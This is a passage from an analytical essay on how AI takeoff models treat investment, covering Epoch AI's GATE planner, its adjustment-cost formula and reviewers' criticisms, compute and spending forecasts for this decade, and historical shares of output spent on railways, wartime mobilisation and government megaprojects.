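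Davidson lists the treatment of investment among the model's main limitations. The model uses what he calls "hacky assumptions" about how spending changes at wake-up, rather than simulating firms that compare the cost of a training run with the profit they expect from it.

Spending in Davidson's model does not respond to how much of AI's value companies capture, how strongly they compete, or the return on additional compute, so the takeoff it predicts could be too fast or too slow. AI companies might capture so little of the value they create that they could not pay for training runs costing more than a few billion dollars, even after everyone had recognised the technology's potential. They might also spend much faster than Davidson assumes, because each feared that a rival would develop advanced AI first. The return on additional compute would fall if AI's work became abundant faster than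 the machinery and materials needed to use it.

Connecting spending to returns requires a different kind of model, such as *GATE*, in which a planner chooses how much to invest, and compute for training and running AI expands the set of tasks that AI can perform. Ryan Greenblatt, in his review *Comments from Ryan*, thinks *GATE* represents how automation earns money that can pay for more chip factories better than earlier models do, including Davidson's.

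## No fixed ceiling: investment chosen by optimisation and slowed by adjustment costs

Epoch AI's *GATE* sets no limit on the share of world output that can go to AI. In each year of a simulation, an imaginary planner divides output among five uses: consumption, ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery, AI hardware, research on better hardware, and research on better algorithms. The five can't add up to more than total output, but no other rule prevents the planner from spending half of output on AI hardware. The planner also decides how to split the world's compute between training AI and running it.

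Economists use planners like this to work out the best use of a society's resources. Epoch AI chose one partly to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies will compete. By default, the planner also has perfect foresight. It knows that AI will eventually be able to do every task and that training such an AI takes about 10^36.5 FLOP of effective compute, so it can calculate what an extra trillion dollars of chips this year will be worth in every later year.

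### Giving up consumption

The planner tries to maximise the total value of consumption, which is the sum over all future years of:

e^(−(β − n)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

Here c is consumption per person in year t, n is population growth (0.25% a year by default), β is the planner's discount rate (5% a year), and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With the default η of 1.45, an extra dollar is worth 63% less to someone once their consumption has doubled and 96% less once it has grown tenfold. A planner who expects AI to make everyone rich therefore has a reason to let people consume more now.

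In the standard theory, an investment is worthwhile for such a planner if its yearly return exceeds β + ηg, where g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The required return is 7.9% at 2% growth and about 27% at 15% growth.

Suppose that spending $25 trillion now would bring full automation forward by one year. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), a discussion of the model by two people who worked on it, puts the world's yearly wage bill at about $50 trillion, a rough value for the extra year. If consumption grows by 2% a year, the investment is worthwhile as long as full automation is less than about nine years away. If consumption grows by 15%, full automation has to be less than three years away. But in an economy growing that fast, an extra year of full automation would be worth far more than $50 trillion, which makes early investment more attractive again.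 In the default run, the planner starts investing heavily at once, so this second effect evidently outweighs the first.

The result depends on η, which is hard to estimate. Epoch AI started from a survey of published estimates that implies a value of about 1.7 for the United States, then lowered it because people in richer countries seem more willing to postpone consumption. Users can set η anywhere from 1 to 6. With η at 6, growth of 15% a year would raise the required return to 95%.

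### The price of expanding quickly

The other restraint on the planner is that compute costs more when the world tries to build a lot of it at once. If I is what new hardware would cost without any such friction, the planner has to pay:

cost = Q / (χaH) × [(1 + aHI/Q)^χ − 1]

Q is the existing stock of compute in FLOP per year, and H is the number of FLOP per year that a dollar of hardware provides. The timescale a sets how soon rapid growth becomes expensive, and the exponent χ sets how steeply the cost then rises. If x is the amount of compute added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, the average price as a multiple of the frictionless price is:

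[(1 + ax)^χ − 1] / (χax)

By default, χ is 4 and a is two years. Adding half the existing stock in a year makes ax equal to 1, so the multiple is (2^4 − 1)/4, or 3.75. Adding an amount equal to the whole existing stock in a year makes ax equal to 2, so the multiple is (3^4 − 1)/8, or 10.

| Compute added in a year, relative to the existing stock | Average price, as a multiple of the frictionless price | Price of the last unit added |
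|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 3.75 | 8 |
| 100% | 10 | 27 |
| 200% | 39 | 125 |

By default, 30% of the stock wears out each year, so just keeping it constant costs the planner 2.3 times what it would without adjustment costs. Spending also has diminishing returns. A budget ten times the cost of doubling the stock would add only 2.2 times the existing stock.

Adjustment costs depend on the size of the compute stock, so each expansion makes the next one cheaper. A planner who knows it will want an enormous amount of compute in ten years has a strong reason to start building now, even at high prices. Steep adjustment costs can therefore slow the growth of compute without keeping the share of output spent on it low.

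### Evidence for the defaults

The exponent of 4 has the least evidence behind it. Economists usually assume an exponent of 2 for ordinary capital, and Epoch AI assumed a higher one for compute because chip production relies on specialised equipment and materials that are hard to scale up. Epoch AI allows a range of 3 to 5 but cites no estimate of the exponent for chips or any similar product. The economist Ben Golub, whom Epoch AI commissioned to write a review, thought readers would need more explanation of the formulas, especially the one for adjustment costs.

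The two-year timescale comes from a study of 635 chip factories that companies started building between 1990 and 2020. The average time from the start of construction to production was 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region. This evidence is relevant, but it measures how long one factory takes to build, while the model requires an estimate of how much more expensive factories become when companies build many at once.

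Epoch AI based its depreciation rate on records from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 18,688 graphics processors. The processors failed after about 2.8 years on average, which implies that about 36% fail each year, and Epoch AI rounded this to 30%. Replacements installed in 2017 often lasted more than three years. The paper justifies fast depreciation partly by how quickly new chips make old ones obsolete, but the Titan figure measures only physical failure.

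The starting value for investment, $200 billion a year, is based on the spending of large AI companies in 2024, which was about $50 billion a quarter. Epoch AI considers anything from $50 billion to $800 billion a year plausible. Its current documentation still gives the same equation and four defaults, although actual spending is now close to $1 trillion a year.

The paper and the documentation both illustrate the timescale with an example that doesn't match the equation. The example puts adjustment costs at about 70% of investment when the exponent is 2, the timescale is one year, and investment equals the value of the existing stock. The equation gives 27%, with the other 73% becoming new capital. With the defaults for compute, adjustment costs take 63%.

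The effect of investment also depends on how much compute existed in 2025, which is uncertain. The paper assumes that 10^28 FLOP a year were available for running AI at the start of that year, and that a dollar of hardware provides 10^18 FLOP a year. If 10^28 were the whole stock, it would be worth only $10 billion at the frictionless price, and spending $200 billion would add about 130% to it at nearly 16 times that price. But the paper also cites an estimate of 3 × 10^29 FLOP a year for all the AI hardware in the world. With that stock, the same $200 billion would add 29%, slightly less than what wears out, so the stock would shrink slightly.

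Another problem is that the equation applies the premium to all growth in computing capacity, whether it comes from more chips or better ones. Hardware efficiency initially improves by 27.5% a year in *GATE*. A factory that switches to a better chip design can supply more FLOP without a second factory, but the planner still pays a higher premium. The evidence about construction times supports a premium only on the number of chips.

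Even real adjustment costs may not be losses to society as a whole. When demand exceeds supply, part of the premium buyers pay becomes extra profit for chip makers and their suppliers, who can spend it on something else. *GATE* treats the whole premium as lost output. That should make its planner too cautious, so this treatment of the premium can't explain why the planner invests so much.

### A fifth to a quarter of world output

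When Epoch AI announced *GATE* in March 2025, it reported that the default run immediately puts 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development. Investment in compute alone could exceed 10% of output, about 50 times the level at the time. The planner takes much of this money from ordinary capital, long before AI produces much in return. Epoch AI gave the 20% figure as an example of the model's "unrealistic predictions".

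Potlogea and Ho's figures from three months later are slightly higher. The planner invests $25 trillion in 2025, or 24% of GWP, which is nearly as much as the world saves for all purposes. In the same run, GWP grows by 23% in 2027, a rate they considered extremely unlikely.

The model has optional parts meant to make these results less extreme. One, an "R&D wedge", accounts for developers not capturing all the benefits of their research. Another makes the planner uncertain about how far automation can go. With both switched on, the initial share of output spent on AI falls from 24% to about 15%. The wedge barely changes the share on its own, so most of the fall comes from uncertainty.

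The wedge is weak partly because the default exponent on research spending is only 0.14. Potlogea and Ho set the wedge to 10, which makes research spending count for a tenth of its actual amount, but with that exponent it slows progress by only 28%. The wedge also leaves out the cost of training models, even though the paper compares a trained model to the results of research, because anyone who has the model can copy it without paying to train it again. A developer whose rivals quickly match its models may be unable to recover what it spent on training them, but the planner counts the full benefit to society.

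The uncertainty in Potlogea and Ho's run is also narrow. The planner gives a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it can reach 100%, but it knows exactly how much compute each step requires. Epoch AI's own estimates of the compute needed for full automation range from 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP, and an investor who took that range seriously would have to consider that full automation might be several decades away.

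### Is the world investing too little?

Potlogea and Ho take the results as some evidence that investment should be higher than it is. If automation could eventually produce value on the scale of the world's wages, investors should be willing to spend a lot to get it sooner. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain why actual investment is so much lower. They suggest that investors may fear regulation or heavy taxes on their profits, doubt that AI can take over physical work, or be reluctant to depart from what others are doing. Investors may also see something important that the model gets wrong, they say.

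That last possibility deserves more weight than they give it. The planner's choice of $25 trillion was about 125 times the $200 billion that large companies spent in 2024. Spending has since risen about fivefold, which suggests that investors had underestimated AI's value, or at least that they now think so, but the planner's figure is still about 25 times current spending. When a model's result differs this much from the choices of people with their own money at stake, its assumptions need strong independent support, and several lack it.

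*GATE*'s most serious weakness is probably its treatment of physical work. It assumes that software running on chips can replace people in every task, including those that would require robots. In Benzell and Fradkin (2025), *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast discussion of the model between two economists, Seth Benzell argues that full automation would require replacing nearly all of today's capital with a different kind. Andrey Fradkin points out that the world has not yet finished replacing its cars with electric ones. Including the cost of robots would lower and delay the return on chips.

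They also complain that users can explore too narrow a range of outcomes. Even with the most pessimistic settings the website allowed, Benzell got world growth of 10% a year in 2030. Both thought a useful planning tool should allow for the possibility of no takeoff. The model assumes that the planner knows a takeoff is coming, so its heavy investment is not independent evidence that investing heavily makes sense.

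### How much of the problem is the planner?

Many criticisms of *GATE* concern its planner, since no single decision-maker controls world investment. But Golub notes that a competitive economy with sufficiently complete markets would choose the planner's solution, except for the effects of research that developers don't capture. A company that rents out chips, for example, only needs customers who will pay for the extra work its chips do, and doesn't have to care about the whole world's welfare.

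Where markets are incomplete, investment could be above or below the planner's optimum. Fradkin guesses that the difficulty of capturing AI's value lowers investment more than racing raises it. Benzell worries more about waste, since racing companies train similar models. He would divide the model's figures for training compute by five, to allow for five leading developers doing the same work. He concedes that this duplication might delay progress by only about a year if compute is growing very quickly.

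Golub also questions whether society would want more investment even if companies were holding back. AI research can create risks that developers don't bear, including biological hazards, political instability and loss of control over weapons. A planner who counted these might spend less than the market does. *GATE*'s planner considers only consumption, so the model cannot show that current investment is too low for society as a whole. Potlogea and Ho briefly express a similar reservation.

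Golub suggests adding taxes and subsidies to the planner's problem, which he considers the easiest way to improve the model. A modeller could then work out how large a tax on AI investment would reproduce what companies actually spend. If the tax had to be several hundred percent, it would be hard to believe that ordinary market failures explain the gap between the model and actual spending. Epoch AI left this for later work, along with any model of competition between AI companies. Because the current version has no prices, wages or interest rates, readers can't compare its predictions with financial markets.

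Greenblatt, in contrast, thinks the model is far too conservative because it effectively ignores AI that works faster or better than people. Even its most aggressive preset scenario was much slower than the takeoff he considers most likely. He particularly wanted to know whether AI could speed up the construction of chip factories or eventually bypass the existing supply chain.

*GATE* keeps the exponent and timescale for adjustment costs fixed no matter how capable AI becomes. If AI could make factories faster to build, expansion would become cheaper over time. The effect on the share of output spent on compute is unclear. Each dollar would buy more, which encourages investment, but a planner who knew that prices were about to fall might wait. Greenblatt's objection is mainly a reason to think the model underestimates how much compute the world could build once AI is advanced. It gives little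 support to the claim that investing $25 trillion in 2025 would have been wise.

### What other growth models find

A planner with perfect foresight doesn't always choose to spend so much. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to DICE, an economic model of climate change. After subtracting climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions, the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary investment and AI investment. AI can raise productivity growth and capital's share of income.

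The analysis covers two possibilities for how much AI is worth. In the first, AI resembles earlier information technology, and output per person grows by about 2.1% a year in the second half of the century. In the second, it resembles an industrial revolution, and growth rises to 4.1% a year by 2100. The optimal share of output to invest in AI in 2100 is 3.3% to 3.7% in the first case and 5.1% to 12.7% in the second. The lower figure in each range assumes weak climate policy, because unchecked warming damages the economy and reduces the future return on AI. Limiting warming to 2°C preserves more of that return.

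| Model run | Share of output invested in AI | Year |
|---|---|---|
| *GATE*, default, March 2025 | 20% | first year |
| Potlogea and Ho, default | 24% | 2025 |
| Potlogea and Ho, with wedge and uncertainty | about 15% | 2025 |
| Ye and colleagues, AI like information technology | 3.3–3.7% | 2100 |
| Ye and colleagues, AI like an industrial revolution | 5.1–12.7% | 2100 |

Ye and colleagues' model has no adjustment costs for AI capital, so its planner could expand that capital more cheaply than *GATE*'s. The planner still invests a much smaller share, probably because AI is worth much less in that model. Even in the more optimistic case, AI only about doubles economic growth, and people keep earning part of the economy's income. In *GATE*, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and AI eventually becomes a perfect substitute for all human labour. The comparison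 is imperfect because the two models differ in many other ways, including how they define AI investment. But it suggests that *GATE*'s large shares come more from its assumptions about what AI will do than from its use of a planner.

*GATE* has one representative household that makes every saving decision, so it makes no difference who receives the income from AI. Other work distinguishes between the savers who would fund the investment. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) separates workers' saving from other saving. It treats AI as "artificial labour" that does people's work but that owners can accumulate like capital, and examines when saving out of other income could sustain the investment without any contribution from workers. Benzell makes the related point that if AI moves most income from workers to owners of capital, future investment will depend on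 how much those owners save, and they may behave very differently from an average household.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which sets out what researchers would need to measure to model AI that improves itself, finds little direct evidence on the link between AI's output and its funding, because AI's measured contribution to GDP is still small relative to its abilities. It suggests using AI companies' budgets for data, compute and researchers instead of the output of the whole economy. These budgets are easier to observe, but researchers would still need a theory of how quickly investors and customers would enlarge them.

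### Choosing the share openly

Benzell advised one of *GATE*'s developers to drop the optimising household and let users set the saving rate themselves. He thought the household served only to determine that rate, and did so in an unrealistic and confusing way. Governments can change national saving greatly by running large deficits, and they could decide to fund a huge AI project for political reasons. Neither choice follows from what an average household would prefer. Fradkin agreed about the government's role but felt less strongly about the proposal.

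Benzell's approach seems better for predicting the next several years. As with Davidson's fixed ceiling, the modeller picks a number. It may be a poor guess, but readers can see it and replace it. It is much harder to see which of *GATE*'s assumptions about risk, discounting, automation and adjustment costs produces a share of 24%, or which of them to change. Spending in *GATE*'s default run also differs from actual spending starting in the first year.

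However, a fixed share stays the same when circumstances change. If a government taxed chips, or if new evidence suggested that full automation was further away than expected, *GATE*'s planner would adjust its investment, and the direction of the change could be informative even if the amounts were not. Epoch AI recommends roughly this use of the model. It describes the results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as its own forecasts, and trusts general patterns more than particular numbers.

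Adjustment costs don't require a planner, so a modeller could instead fix the share of output spent on compute and use *GATE*'s equation to calculate how much compute that money would buy. Suppose the world spent 10% of a $110 trillion economy on AI hardware in the first year. Using the paper's figures for the starting stock, doubling that share to 20% would increase the amount of new compute by only 20% to 25%. If adjustment costs are anywhere near as steep as *GATE* assumes, a higher ceiling would at first mostly raise the price of chips.

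## Ceilings for this decade: forecasts in which funding or supply slows compute growth

A ceiling of 10% of gross world product (GWP) may not limit spending for years if extra money at first mostly raises the price of chips. Forecasts for this decade tend to omit the ceiling and project compute year by year, with growth slowing when chip factories, power supplies or investors can't keep up. Readers can convert each projection to a share of GWP and compare it with the fixed ceilings by assuming that GWP was $110 trillion in 2025 and grows by 3% a year.

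### Is there enough supply until 2030?

Epoch AI's 2024 *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examines whether the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It estimates how much power, chip production and training data will be available by 2030, and how much of each a single developer could obtain. For example, American data centres might have 90 gigawatts of capacity, of which 30 would be available for AI. If one company held a third of that 30 and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would have about 8 gigawatts, with a plausible range of 2 to 45.

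Given all the constraints, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and roughly the level the fourfold trend would reach by then. Power would run short first, then chips. The power estimate now looks cautious, since AI data centres worldwide already had about 30 gigawatts of power capacity at the start of 2026.

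The study left open whether anyone would pay for such a run. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, estimates that the necessary cluster would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of US GDP. Cotra's ceiling was also about $200 billion when she set it, but it applied to a single training run, and a cluster can train many models. The cluster would cost about 0.16% of GWP in 2030. Epoch AI expects each model to cost billions of dollars, or roughly 0.01% of GWP at most, compared with 0.25% for Cotra's ceiling.

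Epoch AI found that companies' spending plans were consistent with the trend until 2028 and saw no compelling reason for it to break before 2030. But its figures imply that the largest training runs would take up a much larger share of the world's AI computing capacity. It estimated that these runs used about 2.5% of capacity while in progress. If training compute grows 1,000-fold in five years and total capacity grows 2.3-fold a year, the largest run in 2030 would need about 39%. Longer runs would reduce that share, but it is far above the 10% that Davidson considers a realistic maximum.

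### Slower growth in chip production

In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expects the world's stock of AI chips to grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, from the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100s to 100 million. The forecast supplements *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within three years, but Dean's estimate of chip production is largely independent of it.

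Dean's growth rate of about 2.25-fold a year combines a 1.35-fold improvement in chip efficiency with a 1.65-fold increase in chip production. Until 2027, the bottlenecks are advanced packaging, which connects processors to memory, and the production of high-bandwidth memory. Dean expects manufacturers to double both capacities each year but to lose some of the gain because newer designs are harder to make.

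Dean expects growth in chip production to fall to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. In 2023, AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's most advanced production lines, so wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, were not scarce. By 2027, AI could need up to 40% of those lines, leaving much less spare capacity to take over.

He forecasts that total spending on AI data centres will rise from $400 billion in 2025 to $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, or from 0.4% to 0.9% of GWP. His figures imply a fairly steady cost of about $40,000 for each H100-sized chip, so spending after 2027 would grow about as fast as chip production. It would reach 1.5% of GWP in 2030 and 10% around 2040. If production instead kept growing 1.65-fold a year, spending would reach 10% around 2032.

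So far, Dean's forecast has been more accurate on chips than on spending. He expected a stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then. But spending is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, a year earlier than he forecast.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026) has a similar slowdown. It expects AI data centres to have about 370 gigawatts of capacity in 2031, with growth falling from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because chip makers can't get enough of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines they need to print the most advanced chips. The forecast follows recent work by the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*. The group's 2025 estimate was higher, at 435 gigawatts by 2030. That is hard to reconcile with Dean's slowdown, because capacity would have to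 almost double every year from the 62 gigawatts he projects for 2027.

At $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt, owning and running 370 gigawatts would cost about $3.1 trillion a year, or 2.4% of GWP. Building the 74 gigawatts added in the final year would cost about $3.3 trillion, not counting the replacement of old servers. If capacity then kept growing 25% a year at the same cost per gigawatt, the yearly cost of owning and running it would reach 10% of GWP around 2038.

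| Forecast | What the money buys | Share of GWP |
|---|---|---|
| Dean, 2027 | All AI data centre spending that year | 0.9% |
| Dean, extended to 2030 | All AI data centre spending that year | 1.5% |
| Europe 2031, for 2031 | A year's use of all AI data centres | 2.4% |
| Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* | The largest training cluster | 0.16% |

The extension to 2030 and the conversion from gigawatts assume steady prices, so a shortage of chips would probably raise these shares.

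### Investors who wait for results

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) attributes the slowdown to investors' caution. Nobody knows how much a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so paying for it all at once could waste a lot of money. Investors are more likely to fund a tenfold increase, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide whether to fund another.

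Each round of compute growth takes longer than the last. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about six months. A new data centre takes one to two years, and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to this lead time, although its article later gives the estimate as eight months.

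OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and its stock of compute was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times, which accumulate as the company grows, would delay this until about 2035 and reduce average growth to about 1.5-fold a year.

A trillion-dollar cluster would equal 0.7% of GWP in 2035, but the company would buy the equipment over several years. At 24 cents a year for each dollar of hardware, using the cluster would cost about 0.16% of GWP annually. Five companies with clusters of that size would together spend about 0.8% of GWP a year. In this forecast, compute growth slows because investors need time to learn, even though the world could easily afford to spend more.

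The slowdown would affect training runs later than total compute. Epoch AI thought developers could keep increasing the compute in their largest runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving those runs a larger share of their chips.

A forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, argues that funding can't sustain the current growth in training compute beyond about 2029 unless AI has a transformative commercial success by then. Without one, repeating this decade's growth would take until about 2050. A simple calculation gives a similar date. If budgets stopped growing and chips delivered 1.3 times as much compute per dollar each year, a thousandfold increase in compute would take 26 years.

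### How long would slower compute growth delay AI?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the delay using a measure of AI progress from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The measure, a model's time horizon, is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that the model can complete with a given reliability. The horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

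Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve through experiments, which also require compute. Further improvements may become harder to find. Over time, algorithmic progress settles at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. If training and experiments each take a constant share of a developer's compute, then:

g(time horizon) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g(compute)

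Here γ is the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. The ratio λ/β is the percentage improvement in algorithms that eventually follows from 1% more experimental compute. Both compute and the time horizon have grown at steady rates, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant. If so, halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

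They checked this with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. A single value of γ fitted both families well, explaining 91% of the variation within them, or 95% after an adjustment for models trained on an inefficient mix of size and data. The best estimate was 0.45, so doubling training compute alone would lengthen the time horizon by about 37%. The largest models did slightly worse than the fit predicted, and they don't consider evidence from only two families decisive.

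The forecast of future compute uses OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported by *The Information*, and holds growth at its 2029–2030 rate after that. It assumes that compute per dollar keeps improving at its past rate. The resulting path stays close to the old trend until about 2028 and then slows.

On this path, AI can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% reliability seven years later than the old trend implies. Week-long tasks at 50% reliability come only two years late, because AI makes most of the necessary progress before compute growth slows. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown.

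When Whitfill and colleagues let γ decline as compute grows, which fits the largest models better, the delay for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth still slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%, even if hiring continues at its old pace.

The biggest assumption, made in the main version, is that only compute limits algorithmic progress, so AI that does research can't speed it up. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. In its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected limits on compute to slow the trend only "somewhat", and more investment in algorithms to make up part of the loss. METR also expected AI to do a substantial part of AI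 research once time horizons reached tens of hours, which would let AI complete month-long tasks sooner.

The spending projection is also a weak guide to the 2030s, because a company's plan for 2030 is little evidence of how fast it will expand in 2035. The authors call the scenario mainly illustrative. The amounts are small compared with Davidson's ceiling. *The Information* put OpenAI's computing bill at $350 billion. Even if OpenAI paid all of that in 2030, it would be less than 0.3% of GWP. If OpenAI still used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute, as it did at the end of 2025, the world total would be at most 2% to 3% of GWP.

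The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) finds a much smaller effect. It uses METR's trend but lets it slow if chip production, investment, recruitment or energy falls short. The group had previously projected a "superhuman coder", roughly an AI that gives a company many fast copies of its best programmer, for January 2027. With typical values for its inputs, the new model gives December 2031. About one year of the five-year difference comes from slower growth in compute and staff. Another year comes from including experimental compute as an input to research, and the rest comes from changes such as a smaller benefit from early AI assistance.

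That one year is the estimated effect of replacing an older forecast of compute and staff with a slower one, not of halting spending growth completely. In the model, AI can also speed up research, and software accounts for most of the progress in most simulations. The gap between one year and seven therefore depends heavily on whether AI systems doing research can make up for scarce compute.

### Could revenue or governments keep compute growing?

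The main objection to a slowdown caused by funding is that revenue from AI could fund its expansion. Epoch AI argued in *AI in 2030* that developers' revenues had been growing about threefold a year and would exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030 at that rate. Investors would then see evidence of AI's value before each new expansion. Dean expected the leading company to earn $140 billion in 2027, more than its $100 billion computing bill. Anthropic's annualised revenue later grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

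This makes a collapse in funding before 2028 look unlikely, but the required spending grows quickly. If capital spending doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion (6% of GWP) in 2030 and $16 trillion (12%) in 2031. Epoch AI thinks fourfold growth in compute would eventually require spending to grow even faster than this. The present trend can therefore continue into the 2030s only if the world economy becomes much larger or spending exceeds Davidson's ceiling.

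Revenue also depends partly on compute. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses AI capabilities to predict revenue instead of extrapolating past revenue growth, so slower data-centre growth would slow both capabilities and revenue. The group hadn't changed its compute inputs since December 2025, although one forecaster had become more optimistic about capital spending.

Revenue does even less to relieve a shortage of factories. A rich developer can outbid other customers for chips, but additional chips can't be made until new production lines are built. The same limit applies to government money. Epoch AI accepts that an "AI Manhattan Project" could shorten some lead times, and that companies can apply for permits before they have funding. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is typical. But a chip factory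 ordered in 2027 would normally start production in 2031 or 2032. For most of this decade, a government could do more to concentrate existing chips in one project than to increase the world's supply.

Epoch AI expects lead times to remain long enough to slow compute growth, though it says there is little evidence on how far extra money could shorten them. Robots could eventually speed up construction, and AI could improve factory designs, but Epoch AI considers both possibilities speculative.

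In November 2026, the AI Futures Project published an update titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. If one happens that year, the wafer shortage Dean expects after 2027 would come too late to prevent it.

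## What share of output past investment booms and mobilisations reached

Spending on AI is still far below Davidson's ceiling of 10% of GWP, so recent data can't show whether that ceiling is realistic. Earlier booms and mobilisations can show how much societies have spent on a single purpose. Cotra based her ceiling on two such cases, both government projects. Her ceiling would have been very different if she had used railway investment or a world war instead.

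### Nine cases compared

The table gives the peak year where possible. Each share of world output is estimated by multiplying the national share by the country's share of world GDP. Country shares for years before 2000 are based mainly on Angus Maddison's historical GDP estimates, which adjust for price differences between countries. The country shares for telecoms and China use market exchange rates.

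| Case | Peak yearly spending | Share of national output | Share of world output | Years from start to peak | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1847 | £44 million | 7–10% | 0.5–0.7% | 3 | Individual shareholders |
| US railways, 1871 | $430 million | nearly 6% | 0.5% | about 6 | Private investors, many of them foreign, with government land grants |
| US electric utilities, 1920s average | $610 million (1929 prices) | 0.7% | 0.15% | over 40 | Private utilities and their investors |
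| US telecoms, 2000 | $120 billion | 1–1.5% | 0.3–0.5% | 3 | Shareholders and lenders |
| Manhattan Project, 1944 | $0.9 billion | 0.4% | 0.1% | 2 | US government |
| Apollo program, 1966 | $3 billion | 0.4% | 0.1% | 5 | US government |
| US military, 1943 | $590 billion (1990 prices) | 42% | 12–13% | 3 | US government, through taxes and war bonds |
| Militaries of six great powers, 1943 | $1.4 trillion (1990 prices) | 49% | 29% | 4 | Governments, with controls on civilian spending |
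| All investment in China, 2011 | $3.5 trillion | 47% | 5% | about 11 | Companies, governments and household savers |

### Why published shares conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from uncertainty about historical GDP. The Property Chronicle puts British railway investment at £44 million in 1847, the peak of the Railway Mania boom. Odlyzko (2012), in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*, gives a range of £460 million to £600 million for GDP in those years, so the share could be from 7% to nearly 10%. FocusEconomics, in *Railway Mania*, uses 7% and says this was half of all investment in Britain.

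Other figures for the same boom look larger because they add up several years. In another paper, Odlyzko puts railway investment in the 1840s boom at 15% to 20% of GDP, apparently over the whole boom. The 2012 paper compares the total to an investment of $4–5 trillion in the United States in 2012, or a quarter to a third of that year's GDP. Over five years, these totals average between 3% and 6% of GDP a year.

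The 6% of GDP usually cited for American railway spending was a brief peak. Advisor Perspectives' *AI spending boom massive not unprecedented* (2025), a reprinted Bloomberg column, divides the economist Melville Ulmer's estimates of railway spending by historical GDP. The share approached 6% in the early 1870s but averaged 2.4% over the 1870s and 1880s. It fell to 0.3% in the depression that followed the financial crisis of 1893. The peak is less certain than the average because Ulmer estimated spending for 1870 to 1872 from miles of new track and construction costs, then scaled the result by a ratio he had calculated for 1873.

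For electrification and telecoms, the share depends on which spending is counted. Private electric utilities in the United States spent about $6.1 billion during the 1920s at 1929 prices, or roughly 0.7% of output. That excludes the motors, wiring and appliances their customers bought. It also excludes the power plants that factories, hotels and electric railways built for themselves, which still made up more than 40% of generating capacity in 1910.

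Estimates for the peak of the American telecoms boom start at about 1% of GDP. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing*, gives 1.2%, and Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, give about 1.5%. The share was 4.6% in late 2000 if all computers, communications equipment and software are counted, according to Advisor Perspectives. But companies had been devoting a growing share of output to information technology for decades, so the boom explains only part of that figure. Similarly, the housing boom explains only part of the 2005 peak in American housing investment, which Slok puts at 6.6% of GDP, because people build a lot of houses in ordinary years too.

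Cotra's figures for the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program are higher than most. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts them at 1% and 2.2% of federal spending in their peak years. Federal spending was over 40% of GDP in 1944 but less than 20% in 1966, so both projects peaked at about 0.4% of GDP. Apollo's peak-year spending was about $3 billion, or roughly $42 billion at recent prices according to The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*.

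Cotra's 3.6% for Apollo's four peak years averages 0.9% a year, more than twice Apollo's share of GDP in its highest single year. She may have included other space spending, since NASA's whole budget was about twice Apollo's. Her 1.7% for the Manhattan Project matches its total cost of about $2 billion divided by a US GDP of $120 billion. That is close to GDP in 1941, but by 1944 GDP was nearly twice as large. On the lower figures, a project at Cotra's ceiling of 5% of one year's GDP would be about twice the size of Manhattan and Apollo's peak years combined.

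### What the cases say about a ceiling

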